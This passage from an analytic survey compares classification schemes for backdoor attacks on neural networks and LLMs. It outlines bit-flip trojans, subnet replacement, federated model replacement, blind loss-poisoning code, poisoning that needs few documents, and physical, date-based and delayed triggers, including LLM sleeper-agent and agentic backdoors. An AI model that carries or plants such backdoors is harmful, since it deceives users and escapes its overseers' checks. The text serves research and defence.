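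The attack succeeded every time and did not affect clean accuracy, because the compiled program explicitly tests each input for the pattern and substitutes the attacker's answer only if the input passes. However, the image trigger is fragile, and Clifford and colleagues say that JPEG compression or random noise could disable this version of the attack.

They describe three ways in which the backdoor could reach a victim:

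- The victim downloads a model that the attacker has already compiled.
- The victim uses a malicious compiler, or a company's compilation service, without checking its code.
- The attacker contributes new code to a legitimate compiler, for instance to support a new chip.

In Gao and colleagues' scheme, the downloaded model would probably count as pretrained, the compilation service as outsourcing and the contributed code as code poisoning. In all three cases the attacker implants the backdoor during compilation, but none of the scheme's six attack surfaces is called compilation.

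Clifford and colleagues offer a much finer classification, with 24 points at which an attacker could insert a backdoor. It divides data preparation into collecting, cleaning, splitting, preprocessing and sampling. It also includes several points for compilation and others for the hardware, the operating system and the software that runs the model. Attacks that fit poorly into Gao and colleagues' scheme have an obvious place in this one. An architectural backdoor falls under architecture design, and the data-ordering attack under the sampling of training data.

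The finer map inconsistently treats some insertion points as activities, such as training, and others as objects, such as the weights after training. An attacker who flips bits in a quantised model's memory exploits the hardware to change the optimised weights, so the attack fits two separate points on the map. The last insertion point is the model's inputs, so the map mixes implantation with activation, as Abbasi and colleagues do. It also does not record who was in a position to act, which Gao and colleagues' category names often make clear.

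### Changing a model that is already in use

Rakin, He and Fan (2019) proposed Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT), which implants a backdoor in a running model by flipping individual bits of its weights. It relies on Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing certain memory locations can flip bits stored nearby. In Gao and colleagues' example, the attacker and the victim are two customers who share a cloud server.

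The attacker knows the network's design and weights and has a small batch of test images, but needs none of the training data. The attack works as follows:

1. Find the neurons just before the output layer that most influence the target class.
2. Calculate a trigger patch that makes these neurons produce large values.
3. Adjust only the weights between these neurons and the output layer, until the network classifies triggered images as the target class and clean images correctly.
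4. Compare the original weights with the adjusted ones in binary form, and list the bits that differ.
5. Flip those bits in the victim's memory.

One bit can matter a great deal. In the usual 8-bit format, 00000101 represents 5 and 10000101 represents −123.

Rakin and colleagues' best-known figure is 84 flipped bits out of 88 million, for a network called ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Their other results show the cost of using so few:

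| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.9% | – |
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

With 84 bit flips, the network lost almost ten percentage points of clean accuracy, which the operator of a live service might notice. About 400 flips reduced the loss to three points. The attack did much worse on a dataset of house numbers. Clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.9%, and the trigger worked only 73.8% of the time.

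Gao and colleagues point out that Rakin and colleagues did not flip the bits in real memory. Rakin's group calculated which bits to change and measured the altered network, but relied on earlier research for the claim that an attacker could make those changes. Their results show that changing a small set of bits is enough to create a backdoor, but not how long it would take to flip 400 chosen bits on a working server or how often the attempt would fail.

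Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, considered this kind of attack unrealistic for a different reason. They argued that an attacker who tricks somebody into running a malicious program may be able to overwrite a file, but can't easily analyse the network on the victim's machine. Their "subnet replacement" attack requires only the network's architecture, which is often public.

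The attacker first trains a very narrow network, often just one channel wide, to output about 0 on clean images and a large number $a$ on triggered ones. If $\tilde F$ is this narrow network and $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde F(x)^2 + \lambda\left(\tilde F(T(x)) - a\right)^2\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between keeping quiet on clean images and responding to the trigger. The malicious program then overwrites a path of the same shape through the victim's network, sets the weights between this path and the rest to zero, and connects its end to the target class. The same narrow network works in any model with that design, whatever its weights, so the attacker can prepare it once and spread it like a computer virus.

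On ImageNet, the trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time in the median run for each of three network designs. The loss of clean accuracy depended on network size. VGG-16, a large network, lost 1.3 percentage points, whereas MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, lost 13.6. This is a weakness for an attack aimed at ordinary users' devices, where compact models are common.

Qi and colleagues also tested delivery of the backdoor in their laboratory on Windows and Linux. Their program intercepted the request to open the model's file and substituted the altered weights as the model loaded. The file on disk stayed the same, so the backdoor existed only in the running model.

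More recent attacks need fewer bit flips. Abbasi and colleagues report that ONEFLIP, published in 2025, can implant a backdoor in a full-precision model by changing a single bit while the model is in use. Full precision may help the attacker, because one flipped bit in the common 32-bit format can multiply a weight by an enormous factor, while a flip in an 8-bit weight can move it by at most 128 steps.

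Two other attacks in the same survey show that bit flips don't always belong to the post-deployment stage. Cai and colleagues (2024) use Rowhammer while the victim is fine-tuning a model, so the tampering happens during training. In the attack by Dong and colleagues (2023), the attacker publishes a model that appears harmless and later backdoors it by flipping a single bit. This attack uses two of Gao and colleagues' surfaces. If "implantation" means that the model responds to a trigger, it is complete only after the flip.

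Recording the moments separately makes such cases easier to compare:

| Attack | What puts the backdoor in place | When it becomes functional |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | The attacker's retraining of a published model | When the victim adapts the model and includes the target class |
| *Qu-ANTI-zation* | The attacker's training | When an honest user quantises the model |
| QURA | Malicious rounding | After quantisation |
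| ImpNet | A malicious compiler | After compilation |
| Subnet replacement | New weights written to the file or substituted during loading | When the altered model is running |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | Bit flips in memory | After enough of the chosen bits have flipped |
| Dong and colleagues' attack | The attacker's training, then a bit flip | After the flip |

### One attack under two headings

Li and colleagues classify the Targeted Bit Trojan as a weights-oriented attack, alongside others that search for small, harmful changes to a trained network. This grouping emphasizes the technique and makes it natural to compare how many weights each attack alters. Gao and colleagues classify the Trojan as a post-deployment attack, which emphasizes that the attacker must get onto the victim's machine. Their classification also makes clear that the victim could train the model on clean data, test it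 properly and still end up running a backdoored one.

If the attacker used the same calculation but wrote the altered bits into a model file and published it, the weights, trigger and success rate would be identical. Li and colleagues would keep the attack in the same category, but Gao and colleagues would move it from post-deployment to pretrained. This distinction would help a company decide whether to check its downloads or its servers, but a researcher looking for related techniques would find the two versions in different categories.

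Subnet replacement is harder to classify by what the attacker alters. Li and colleagues group it with attacks that modify a network's structure, such as Tang and colleagues' added module. Qi and colleagues distinguish subnet replacement from added modules because it only overwrites weights and leaves the architecture unchanged. Li and colleagues' grouping is also defensible, because the zeroed connections isolate the new path so thoroughly that it works like a separate module. Classified by stage, subnet replacement belongs with the bit trojan, because both can backdoor a clean model after its owner has deployed it.

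## Classification by the attacker's access and knowledge

Several researchers sort attackers by what they can change and what they know, because the stage of an attack doesn't show how much control the attacker has. For example, a cloud provider that trains a network for a customer and a phone owner who takes part in federated learning both act during training, but the provider can change every example and setting, while the phone owner controls one contribution among many.

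### The ladder from dataset to model

Li and colleagues distinguish three scenarios by what the victim takes from somebody else:

| The victim adopts | The attacker can change | The defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Training set | Training set, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
| A training platform | Training set, training schedule | Trained model, inference pipeline |
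| A finished model | Training set, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model if the victim has its files |

The training schedule consists of settings such as the step size. The inference pipeline is everything that happens to an input when the model is in use, such as blurring each image before the model receives it. A malicious platform also determines the weights, but Li and colleagues assume that it leaves the network's structure unchanged, as in BadNets.

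The attacker's control increases down the table, while the defender's decreases. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for one scenario could also occur in any scenario below it. For example, a model publisher can poison its own training set just as a malicious dataset supplier would.

This holds if the victim uses the model as delivered, but less reliably if the victim trains it further. The victim trains directly on a poisoned dataset but not on a publisher's poisoned examples, so the publisher's backdoor has to survive whatever training the victim adds. The Swedish sign experiment in BadNets showed that a backdoor can survive further training but work much less well afterwards.

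The ladder also compares attackers only by how much control they have over a victim they can already reach. For example, a malicious platform or publisher cannot attack a hospital that trains its own network on public images, but a dataset supplier could.

### Attackers who can't choose the labels

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, distinguish two levels of attacker control. Under full control, the attacker trains the network and can choose the examples, labels, loss function and settings. Under partial control, someone else trains the network and the attacker interferes with data collection. Some of these attackers can also assign false labels. The others must use a clean-label attack, because the victim labels the examples.

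Suppose an attacker wants a trigger to make a network classify images as deer. With clean labels, they can only put the trigger on pictures of deer. The network can already recognise those by their antlers, so it can classify them without learning the trigger. Li and colleagues credit Turner and colleagues with the first solution, which was to alter the pictures with adversarial perturbations or a generative model before adding the trigger. This made the ordinary features less useful, so that the network would rely on the trigger.

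Calculating such perturbations requires a model. An attacker who can't see the victim's network may have to train a substitute and hope that the altered pictures also work on the victim's. Clean-label attackers therefore control less than attackers who can assign false labels, but may need more knowledge and computing power.

The poisoning rate of a clean-label attack can also be misleadingly low. Guo and colleagues distinguish the share of poisoned examples in the whole dataset from the share within one class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 of them deer. If the attacker poisons 500 deer images, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate among deer is 10%.

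False labels are riskier under partial control, because anyone who inspects the dataset might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Guo and colleagues think an attacker who uses them can still avoid detection if the poisoning rate is very low. They cite an attack by Chen and colleagues on face recognition, which used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with a poisoning rate of about 0.01%.

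The two levels leave out some important attackers. A federated-learning client does more than supply data but doesn't run the whole training process. An attacker who tampers with the training code may never touch the data. Guo and colleagues deliberately exclude federated learning. They also exclude attacks that edit weights or architecture directly, which they consider inflexible and of limited interest.

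### Six capabilities and four attackers

Vassilev and colleagues list separate capabilities instead of levels. An attacker may have any combination of these six:

- training data control: inserting or changing some of the training examples
- model control: changing the model's parameters, including through malicious updates in federated learning
- testing data control: changing inputs during use
- label limit: having no say over the labels of the poisoned examples
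- source code control: changing the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and third-party libraries
- query access: sending inputs to the model and reading its answers.

The label limit is a restriction, and control of testing data matters for activating a backdoor, not implanting it. But the list covers attackers that the two levels miss. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoor, which tampers only with random numbers, falls under source code control.

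Model control is the least precise item. It covers both a publisher who can set every weight and a federated client whose update the server averages with many others. To compare such attackers, it helps to score each of them for control over five things, with 0 for none, 1 for partial and 2 for full control:

| Attacker | Data | Labels | Loss code | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
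| Data contributor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federated-learning client | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier of training code | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model publisher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The weights column covers only attackers who set weights directly, since all four attackers influence weights indirectly. The code supplier here has compromised only the part of the program that calculates the loss. A data contributor who can't choose labels would score (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

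One attacker $a$ dominates another attacker $b$ if

$$a_i \geq b_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad a_i > b_i \ \text{ for at least one } i.$$

The publisher dominates the other three, and the federated client dominates the data contributor because it can copy the contributor's attack by poisoning its local data and then training honestly. Neither the contributor nor the client dominates the code supplier, and the code supplier doesn't dominate them. The contributor can attack a team that writes all its own code, while the code supplier can attack a team that trains only on pictures from its own secure cameras, which outsiders can't poison.

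This is a partial order, because some pairs of attackers can't be ranked. Li and colleagues can rank all three of their attackers because all three control the training set. Their ranking would no longer be complete if it included the code supplier, who controls part of the training process but not the dataset.

The publisher's place at the top also depends on whose training the scores describe. If the victim fine-tunes the model on other data, the publisher controls only the initial weights and the design, not the data, its labels or the loss. The publisher's score for the victim's training run is then about (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which no longer dominates the score of somebody who contributes to the fine-tuning dataset.

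### Model replacement in federated learning

A score of 1 can hide large differences, as attacks on federated learning show. In the simplest version, the server sends the current weights $G$ to $n$ clients, each client trains them further, and the server averages what it gets back. Suppose a malicious client wants the shared model to have the weights $X$. Late in training the honest clients change little, so they return roughly $G$. The attacker can then submit

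$$L = G + n(X - G).$$

The average of $n-1$ copies of $G$ and one copy of $L$ is exactly $X$. For example, suppose there are 100 clients, one weight is currently 0.20, and the attacker wants it to be 0.23. If the attacker submits 3.20 and the other 99 clients submit 0.20, the average is 0.23. Researchers call this attack model replacement.

In that round, partial control over the weights gives the attacker almost full control. But if the server limits each client's change to 0.05, the attacker can move the average by only 0.0005. A client's power therefore depends on the server's averaging rule as well as on the client's access.

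### Changing the loss without seeing the data

Gao and colleagues say that code poisoning has the "weakest attack assumption" of their six attack surfaces, because the attacker can't observe or access the training data or the model's architecture. They cite as an example the attack described earlier that alters the loss calculation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call this attack blind for similar reasons, but assume that the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and which architectures the victim might use.

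The attacker's code adds up to three losses during training:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{m} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}.$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the ordinary loss, $\ell_{m^*}$ is the loss on the triggered examples, and $\ell_{ev}$ is an optional loss that helps the backdoor evade a defence. The coefficients are hard to choose. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network won't learn its real task. The right values depend on the data and the model. A malicious trainer could try several values, but a blind attacker can't change the code after releasing it or measure how well the attack worked.

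Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solve this by having the code calculate the coefficients on the victim's machine. It works out the gradient of each loss and finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha}\left\|\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i\right\|^2, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,\quad \alpha_i \geq 0.$$

In a network with only two weights, the gradient might be (3, 0) for the ordinary task and (0, 1) for the backdoor. With equal coefficients, their average is (1.5, 0.5), and a small step in the opposite direction reduces the ordinary loss nine times as much as the backdoor loss. The shortest average is (0.3, 0.9), with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, and a small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses equally. The network can therefore learn both tasks even though the attacker knows neither gradient.

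The extra calculations slow training, which might attract attention. To limit the slowdown, the code can reuse old coefficients or start the attack only when the network has nearly finished learning.

A blind attacker sees nothing, but the attacker's code can access the model, the current batch, the labels and the loss criterion, so being blind limits the attacker much less than one might expect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the method to put single-pixel and physical backdoors into ImageNet models. They also report that the extra loss this code adds, which a data contributor could not add, can evade every type of defence they analysed.

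Of the four attackers, the code supplier can see the least. A data contributor sees their own examples, and a federated client receives the shared model. But the code supplier does not rank last by what they can change, since they have full control over the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make a narrower claim than Gao and colleagues, that the code-only attacker is weaker than one who trains or directly modifies the model. The scores above support this.

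The term "weakest assumption" also doesn't account for how hard it is to get malicious code into a victim's software. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that manual review is the only defence against this in open-source machine-learning frameworks. In three of the most popular code repositories, the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the output), not its value. But a contributor to a web-scraped dataset may not face any review.

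### Knowledge and the meanings of "black-box"

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which properties of an example the attacker can read
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has
- Leverage: which properties of an example the attacker can change.

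The first three describe the attacker's knowledge, and only leverage describes control. The three kinds of knowledge need to be separate because an attacker may have one without the others. For example, a program that detects malicious apps may have a public architecture but private training data, and the attacker may know only some of the features it uses. An attacker with such partial knowledge has to prepare poisoned examples on a substitute model, and those examples may fail on the real one.

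Suciu and colleagues designed FAIL for attackers who craft examples, and tested it with targeted poisoning that uses no trigger. It can describe an attacker who contributes data, but not one who controls the loss or the weights, because its leverage dimension covers only the features of examples. FAIL is still useful for checking published attacks. For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues ask whether a paper states the attacker's limits and whether it tests the attack under them. They found that many papers leave some of these limits unstated.

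Papers often describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. Li and colleagues base them on whether the attacker knows the training set. Gao and colleagues, writing about adversarial examples, call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs, and a grey-box attacker as anyone in between.

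Applied to two attackers with opposite kinds of knowledge, these definitions disagree almost completely:

| Attacker | Li and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the public training set, but not the victim's network | White-box | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Has the published network, but not its private training set | Black-box | White-box | Grey-box |

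Even within one research area, the same term can mean different things. Suciu and colleagues point out that one "black-box" attacker in earlier work knows all the features a model uses, while another has only the raw data. Comparing two black-box attacks therefore requires checking what each attacker lacks.

A different problem arises when one scale combines knowledge with control and goals. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for detecting backdoors in trained classifiers and considers three attackers. The basic attacker poisons the training set without seeing the original examples or influencing the training process. The advanced attacker also wants to escape human inspection or existing defences, and can train a substitute model or control the victim's training. The adaptive attacker fully controls training, knows the defence completely and tries to defeat it.

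This scheme works better as a series of increasingly hard tests for a detector than as a classification of attackers. Wang and colleagues list clean-label attacks as advanced because they are stealthier, although a clean-label attacker can't change the labels and a basic attacker can. They describe the all-to-all attack from BadNets as adaptive because it gets past defences that look for a single target class, but it needs only relabelled training data, and Gu and colleagues published it before those defences existed. An attacker who has read about the defence but can only contribute data to a public dataset fits none of the three descriptions.

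### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Most papers express how much of the training data a contributor must control as a poisoning rate, the percentage of the data that is poisoned. This long made poisoning large language models seem impractical, because larger models train on more text, and a fixed percentage of that text soon becomes a very large amount.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (short pieces of text). The attack worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally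 without it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Ranking contributors by the percentage of training data they poison would rate the attacker of the largest model as more than 20 times weaker than the attacker of the smallest, even though both planted the same number of documents and got the same result. The number of poisoned documents is a better measure of their effort. It also suggests that larger datasets help the attacker, because they offer more places to plant the same 250 documents.

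Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack was similarly successful at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

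However, the figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Two papers from 2026 show how much the number of poisoned examples needed can vary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters so that a trigger makes it call an outside tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common at around 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the data. But the clean examples kept the behaviour tied to the trigger, so an attacker whose poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones risked exposing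 the backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a less successful attack on a model of the same size, trained on 100 billion tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model take harmful actions as an agent. After all later training, 2,500 poisoned documents produced the behaviour on 1.4% of prompts and 50,000 documents on 0.8%, even though a prompt counted if just one of 32 tries succeeded. With a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the figure rose to 20%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but 250 documents would clearly not have been enough here.

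Document counts are also hard to compare because documents vary in length. If the poisoning rates in that experiment refer to tokens, each poisoned document had only about 200 tokens, compared with an average of 1,680 in the study by Souly and colleagues. The 2,500 documents would then contain about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

The percentage of corrupted training text remains useful for studying damage other than backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how a language model's general quality declines as that percentage grows, but it doesn't measure whether a backdoor works.

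How much effort it takes to plant an example also depends on how the attacker reaches the dataset. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker who takes over a listed address can change the image there. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for roughly $60.

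An attacker who posts comments on other people's websites is much less likely to succeed with each attempt. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a language model's training data. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the dataset would take about 190,000 comments, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

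## Who supplies the trigger

An attacker who sets every weight in a road-sign network still doesn't control what a car's camera photographs. Getting the trigger into an input is a separate capability, and some backdoors require much more of it than others. The scores in the previous section don't include this capability because they cover only what an attacker can change before deployment.

Vassilev and colleagues treat the attacker's control of testing data as essential, calling backdoor attacks "the only attacks in the literature that require both training and testing data control". Adversarial examples require control only of testing data (changing inputs during use), and targeted poisoning requires control only of training data, so backdoor attacks would differ from both if the claim holds.

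Li and colleagues seem to hold the opposite view, since their comparison of backdoor and adversarial attacks lists the model's use as outside the backdoor attacker's control. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as control, because Li and colleagues mainly mean repeated queries to the model, while Vassilev and colleagues mainly mean the input itself. But Li and colleagues' survey also says that most backdoor attackers have to edit an image digitally to activate the backdoor, which is what NIST means by testing data control.

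### Editing an input or placing an object

The bright pixels in the corner of a BadNets digit are a digital trigger, which someone has to write into the image file. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* that this requires access to the image-processing pipeline while the system is running. Such access is a strong assumption when someone else owns the camera, but a weaker one when attackers supply the input themselves, as when the loan applicants in Goldwasser and colleagues' example fill in their own forms or a chatbot's user types a trigger into a prompt.

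An attacker can also avoid the pipeline by wearing the trigger. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and white tape. They trained three face-recognition networks on data in which 25% of the images showed the trigger and were mislabeled. Five of the objects worked at least 94% of the time in every network, and the tape worked 81% to 98%.

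Clip-on earrings worked less often, 58% to 85% of the time, because the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face. Earrings that the researchers digitally moved onto the face worked 99% of the time, while sunglasses moved off the face worked only 81%. An attacker who relies on objects therefore has less choice about where to put the trigger.

In the same study, the researchers poisoned some training sets with images to which they had digitally added sunglasses and bandanas, and real ones then activated the backdoor about as well. The trigger was digital at implantation and physical at activation, so a paper that calls its trigger "physical" should specify at which stage.

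Digital triggers often fail when they are photographed. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the survey, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a 3×3 square in one corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%, and mirroring the whole image cut it to about 1%. They then randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, and the new backdoor worked every time, even after the same changes. It also worked on printed images photographed from near and far, while the ordinary backdoor failed. The paper reports the photograph results only for a few randomly chosen images and gives no success rate.

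Sometimes the victim unintentionally makes the trigger robust. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues' training program flipped, rotated and shifted the images, a routine way to get more training examples from a small dataset. This may partly explain why their objects worked so well as triggers.

Audio triggers also lose some of their effect when played through a loudspeaker. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes a test on 204 recordings with a one-second trigger. The attack on a speech recogniser was strongest when the model received the digital files directly, but the word error rate was still at least 80% when a loudspeaker played them one metre from a microphone.

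A sticker left on a road sign affects every car that passes. *FIGhost* (2025) treats this as a weakness because the attacker can't easily control the timing of the attack and risks being seen when returning to remove the sticker. It proposes fluorescent ink as a more flexible trigger.

### Triggers the attacker never touches

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes semantic backdoors, which respond to inputs nobody has modified. For example, a network might classify every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker only has to wait for the network to receive an image of such a car.

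One argument for semantic backdoors is that they take less work than adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor makes every car that runs the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to interfere twice to get the result an adversarial attacker gets by interfering once. This criticism would apply to every backdoor if NIST's statement were true of them all. Even for pixel patterns, the criticism is too harsh, because only an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger freely.

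An attacker may still have to supply a trigger that is called "semantic". Bagdasaryan and colleagues also use the word for features that only the attacker can supply, such as a special hat. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses it for sunglasses and for a small blue cap symbol above a road sign. Both look natural, but someone has to wear the glasses or put up the symbol. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a semantic trigger is a natural feature of the input, such as a green car.

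In text attacks, ordinary users can supply the trigger by accident. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammar mistakes in search queries as triggers, so people who make them are more likely to see the attacker's content. Common triggers reach more people but are easier to notice. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often 5,000 general queries set off backdoors with triggers made of ordinary words. The rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for a one-word trigger and 0.1% to 0.2% for a three-word combination. A service with a million similar queries a day would have roughly 10,000 unplanned activations with one word and 1,000 to 2,000 with three.

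The model itself can supply the trigger. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in one of the model's earlier answers. The paper favours "dormant", because questions about volcanoes or unused bank accounts can lead the model to write it. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss this trigger.

Other backdoors wait for a date or an event. In the Sleeper Agents study of language models, one trigger was the year stated in the input. Software around a model often adds the date automatically, so the backdoor can activate without anyone deliberately supplying the trigger. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Any user who pastes in recent news can then activate the backdoor. A developer could test for it with headlines from the months between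 the end of the training data and the model's release, but would first have to suspect this kind of trigger.

### What the trigger categories assume

Li and colleagues sort triggers by several properties, including whether they are visible and whether they are the same for every input. These properties describe the trigger, but they also imply something about what the attacker can do:

| Category | Definition | What the attacker may need |
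|---|---|---|
| Invisible | Neither a person nor a program recognises the triggered input as malicious | Precise control of the digital file |
| Sample-specific | Each input has its own trigger | The input in advance, a program that makes its trigger and sometimes control of the training loss |
| Physical | The real world is involved in making the triggered input | Somebody at the scene with the right object |
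| Semantic | The trigger is part of the input's content | Nothing if the feature is common, but somebody to supply it if it is rare |

Invisible triggers are often hard to use in the physical world. Abbasi and colleagues report that making a trigger harder to see often makes it more fragile when the image goes through physical changes. Sunglasses used as a trigger are easy to see, but a guard has no reason to suspect somebody for wearing them.

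Attacks that use sample-specific triggers differ in the access to training they require. The first such attack required control of the training loss, which rules out an attacker who only contributes data. A later one requires only poisoned examples, made with steganography (hiding information inside an image). In both cases, an attacker who wants to activate the backdoor with a new image has to process that image first.

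The same applies to text. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), the attacker gives each text to a language model, which writes a sentence that fits the context and serves as the trigger. The attacker can easily do this with their own messages, but would have to intercept a stranger's message to add a trigger to it.

Some triggers add nothing to the input. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) use rotation to a particular angle as the trigger. An attacker who has access to the image file can rotate the image directly, but otherwise has to tilt the object or the camera. *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that only a few kinds of object can be rotated this way in the real world.

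### Delayed and gradual activation

In all these categories, activation is a single event in which the model receives an input with the trigger and gives the harmful answer. The delayed attacks in Gao and colleagues' survey, on systems that make a sequence of decisions, were an earlier exception. Recent work on language models separates the trigger from the harm much further.

Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, describe an attacker who adds a module to a model before distributing it. The module counts how often the trigger has appeared and suppresses the backdoor until the count reaches a threshold $c$. In simplified form, the answer to input $x_t$ is

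$$y_t = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x_t \text{ contains the trigger and } O_t \geq c,\\ f(x_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y^*$ is the attacker's answer, $f$ is the model's normal behaviour and $O_t$ is the count so far. In their example, customers ask a financial chatbot for its analysis of a certain stock. It answers sensibly until the question has come up 10,000 times, then tells everyone to buy. The customers supply all the triggers between them, and the same question gets a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next.

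On four text-classification benchmarks, the backdoor worked about 99% of the time once the count reached the threshold, and accuracy on clean inputs was above 94%. However, the experiments used rare words as triggers, so they are weak evidence that the method works with common ones. The count also has to persist between conversations. If a company ran 100 copies of the model with separate counts, each copy would have to reach the threshold.

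Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, make the harm itself gradual. Their attacker installs a controller that counts how many different trigger terms have appeared in users' requests. These are ordinary words that fit naturally into a question. The controller then adds a hidden token to the request, which selects one of four stages:

1. The reasoning and the answer are both correct.
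2. The reasoning leaves out a necessary step, but the answer is correct.
3. The reasoning contains an error, but the answer is still correct.
4. The reasoning and the answer are both wrong.

A tester who checked only the final answers would notice nothing before the fourth stage. Imu and colleagues define a success rate for each stage because the attack has no single one.

It isn't obvious who supplies the trigger here. Users type the visible terms, but the model has learned to respond to the hidden token, which comes from the attacker's controller. The attacker has no access to the system after deployment, but software they installed earlier still alters its inputs.

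Some triggers never appear in an input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger, so the victim supplies it. It also cites one that spreads pieces of the trigger over a conversation. A useful record of attacks like these would give the times when the trigger first appeared, when its condition was fully met and when the model first produced harmful output.

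### How much of NIST's statement holds

The previous section scored attackers from 0 to 2 on five kinds of control. A sixth score, for inputs at use, separates attacks that would otherwise look the same:

| Way of activating the backdoor | Control of inputs at use |
|---|---|
| Editing any image that a deployed camera sends to the model | 2 |
| Editing one's own input, or wearing or placing an object | 1 |
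| Waiting for a common feature, a date, an event or an ordinary phrase | 0 |

NIST's statement is right about the first row, and about the second if testing data control includes changing the scene in front of a camera as well as the image. It is wrong about the third, where the attacker controls no inputs. Imu and colleagues' attack would score 2 if the installed controller counts, and 0 if only what the attacker can do after deployment counts.

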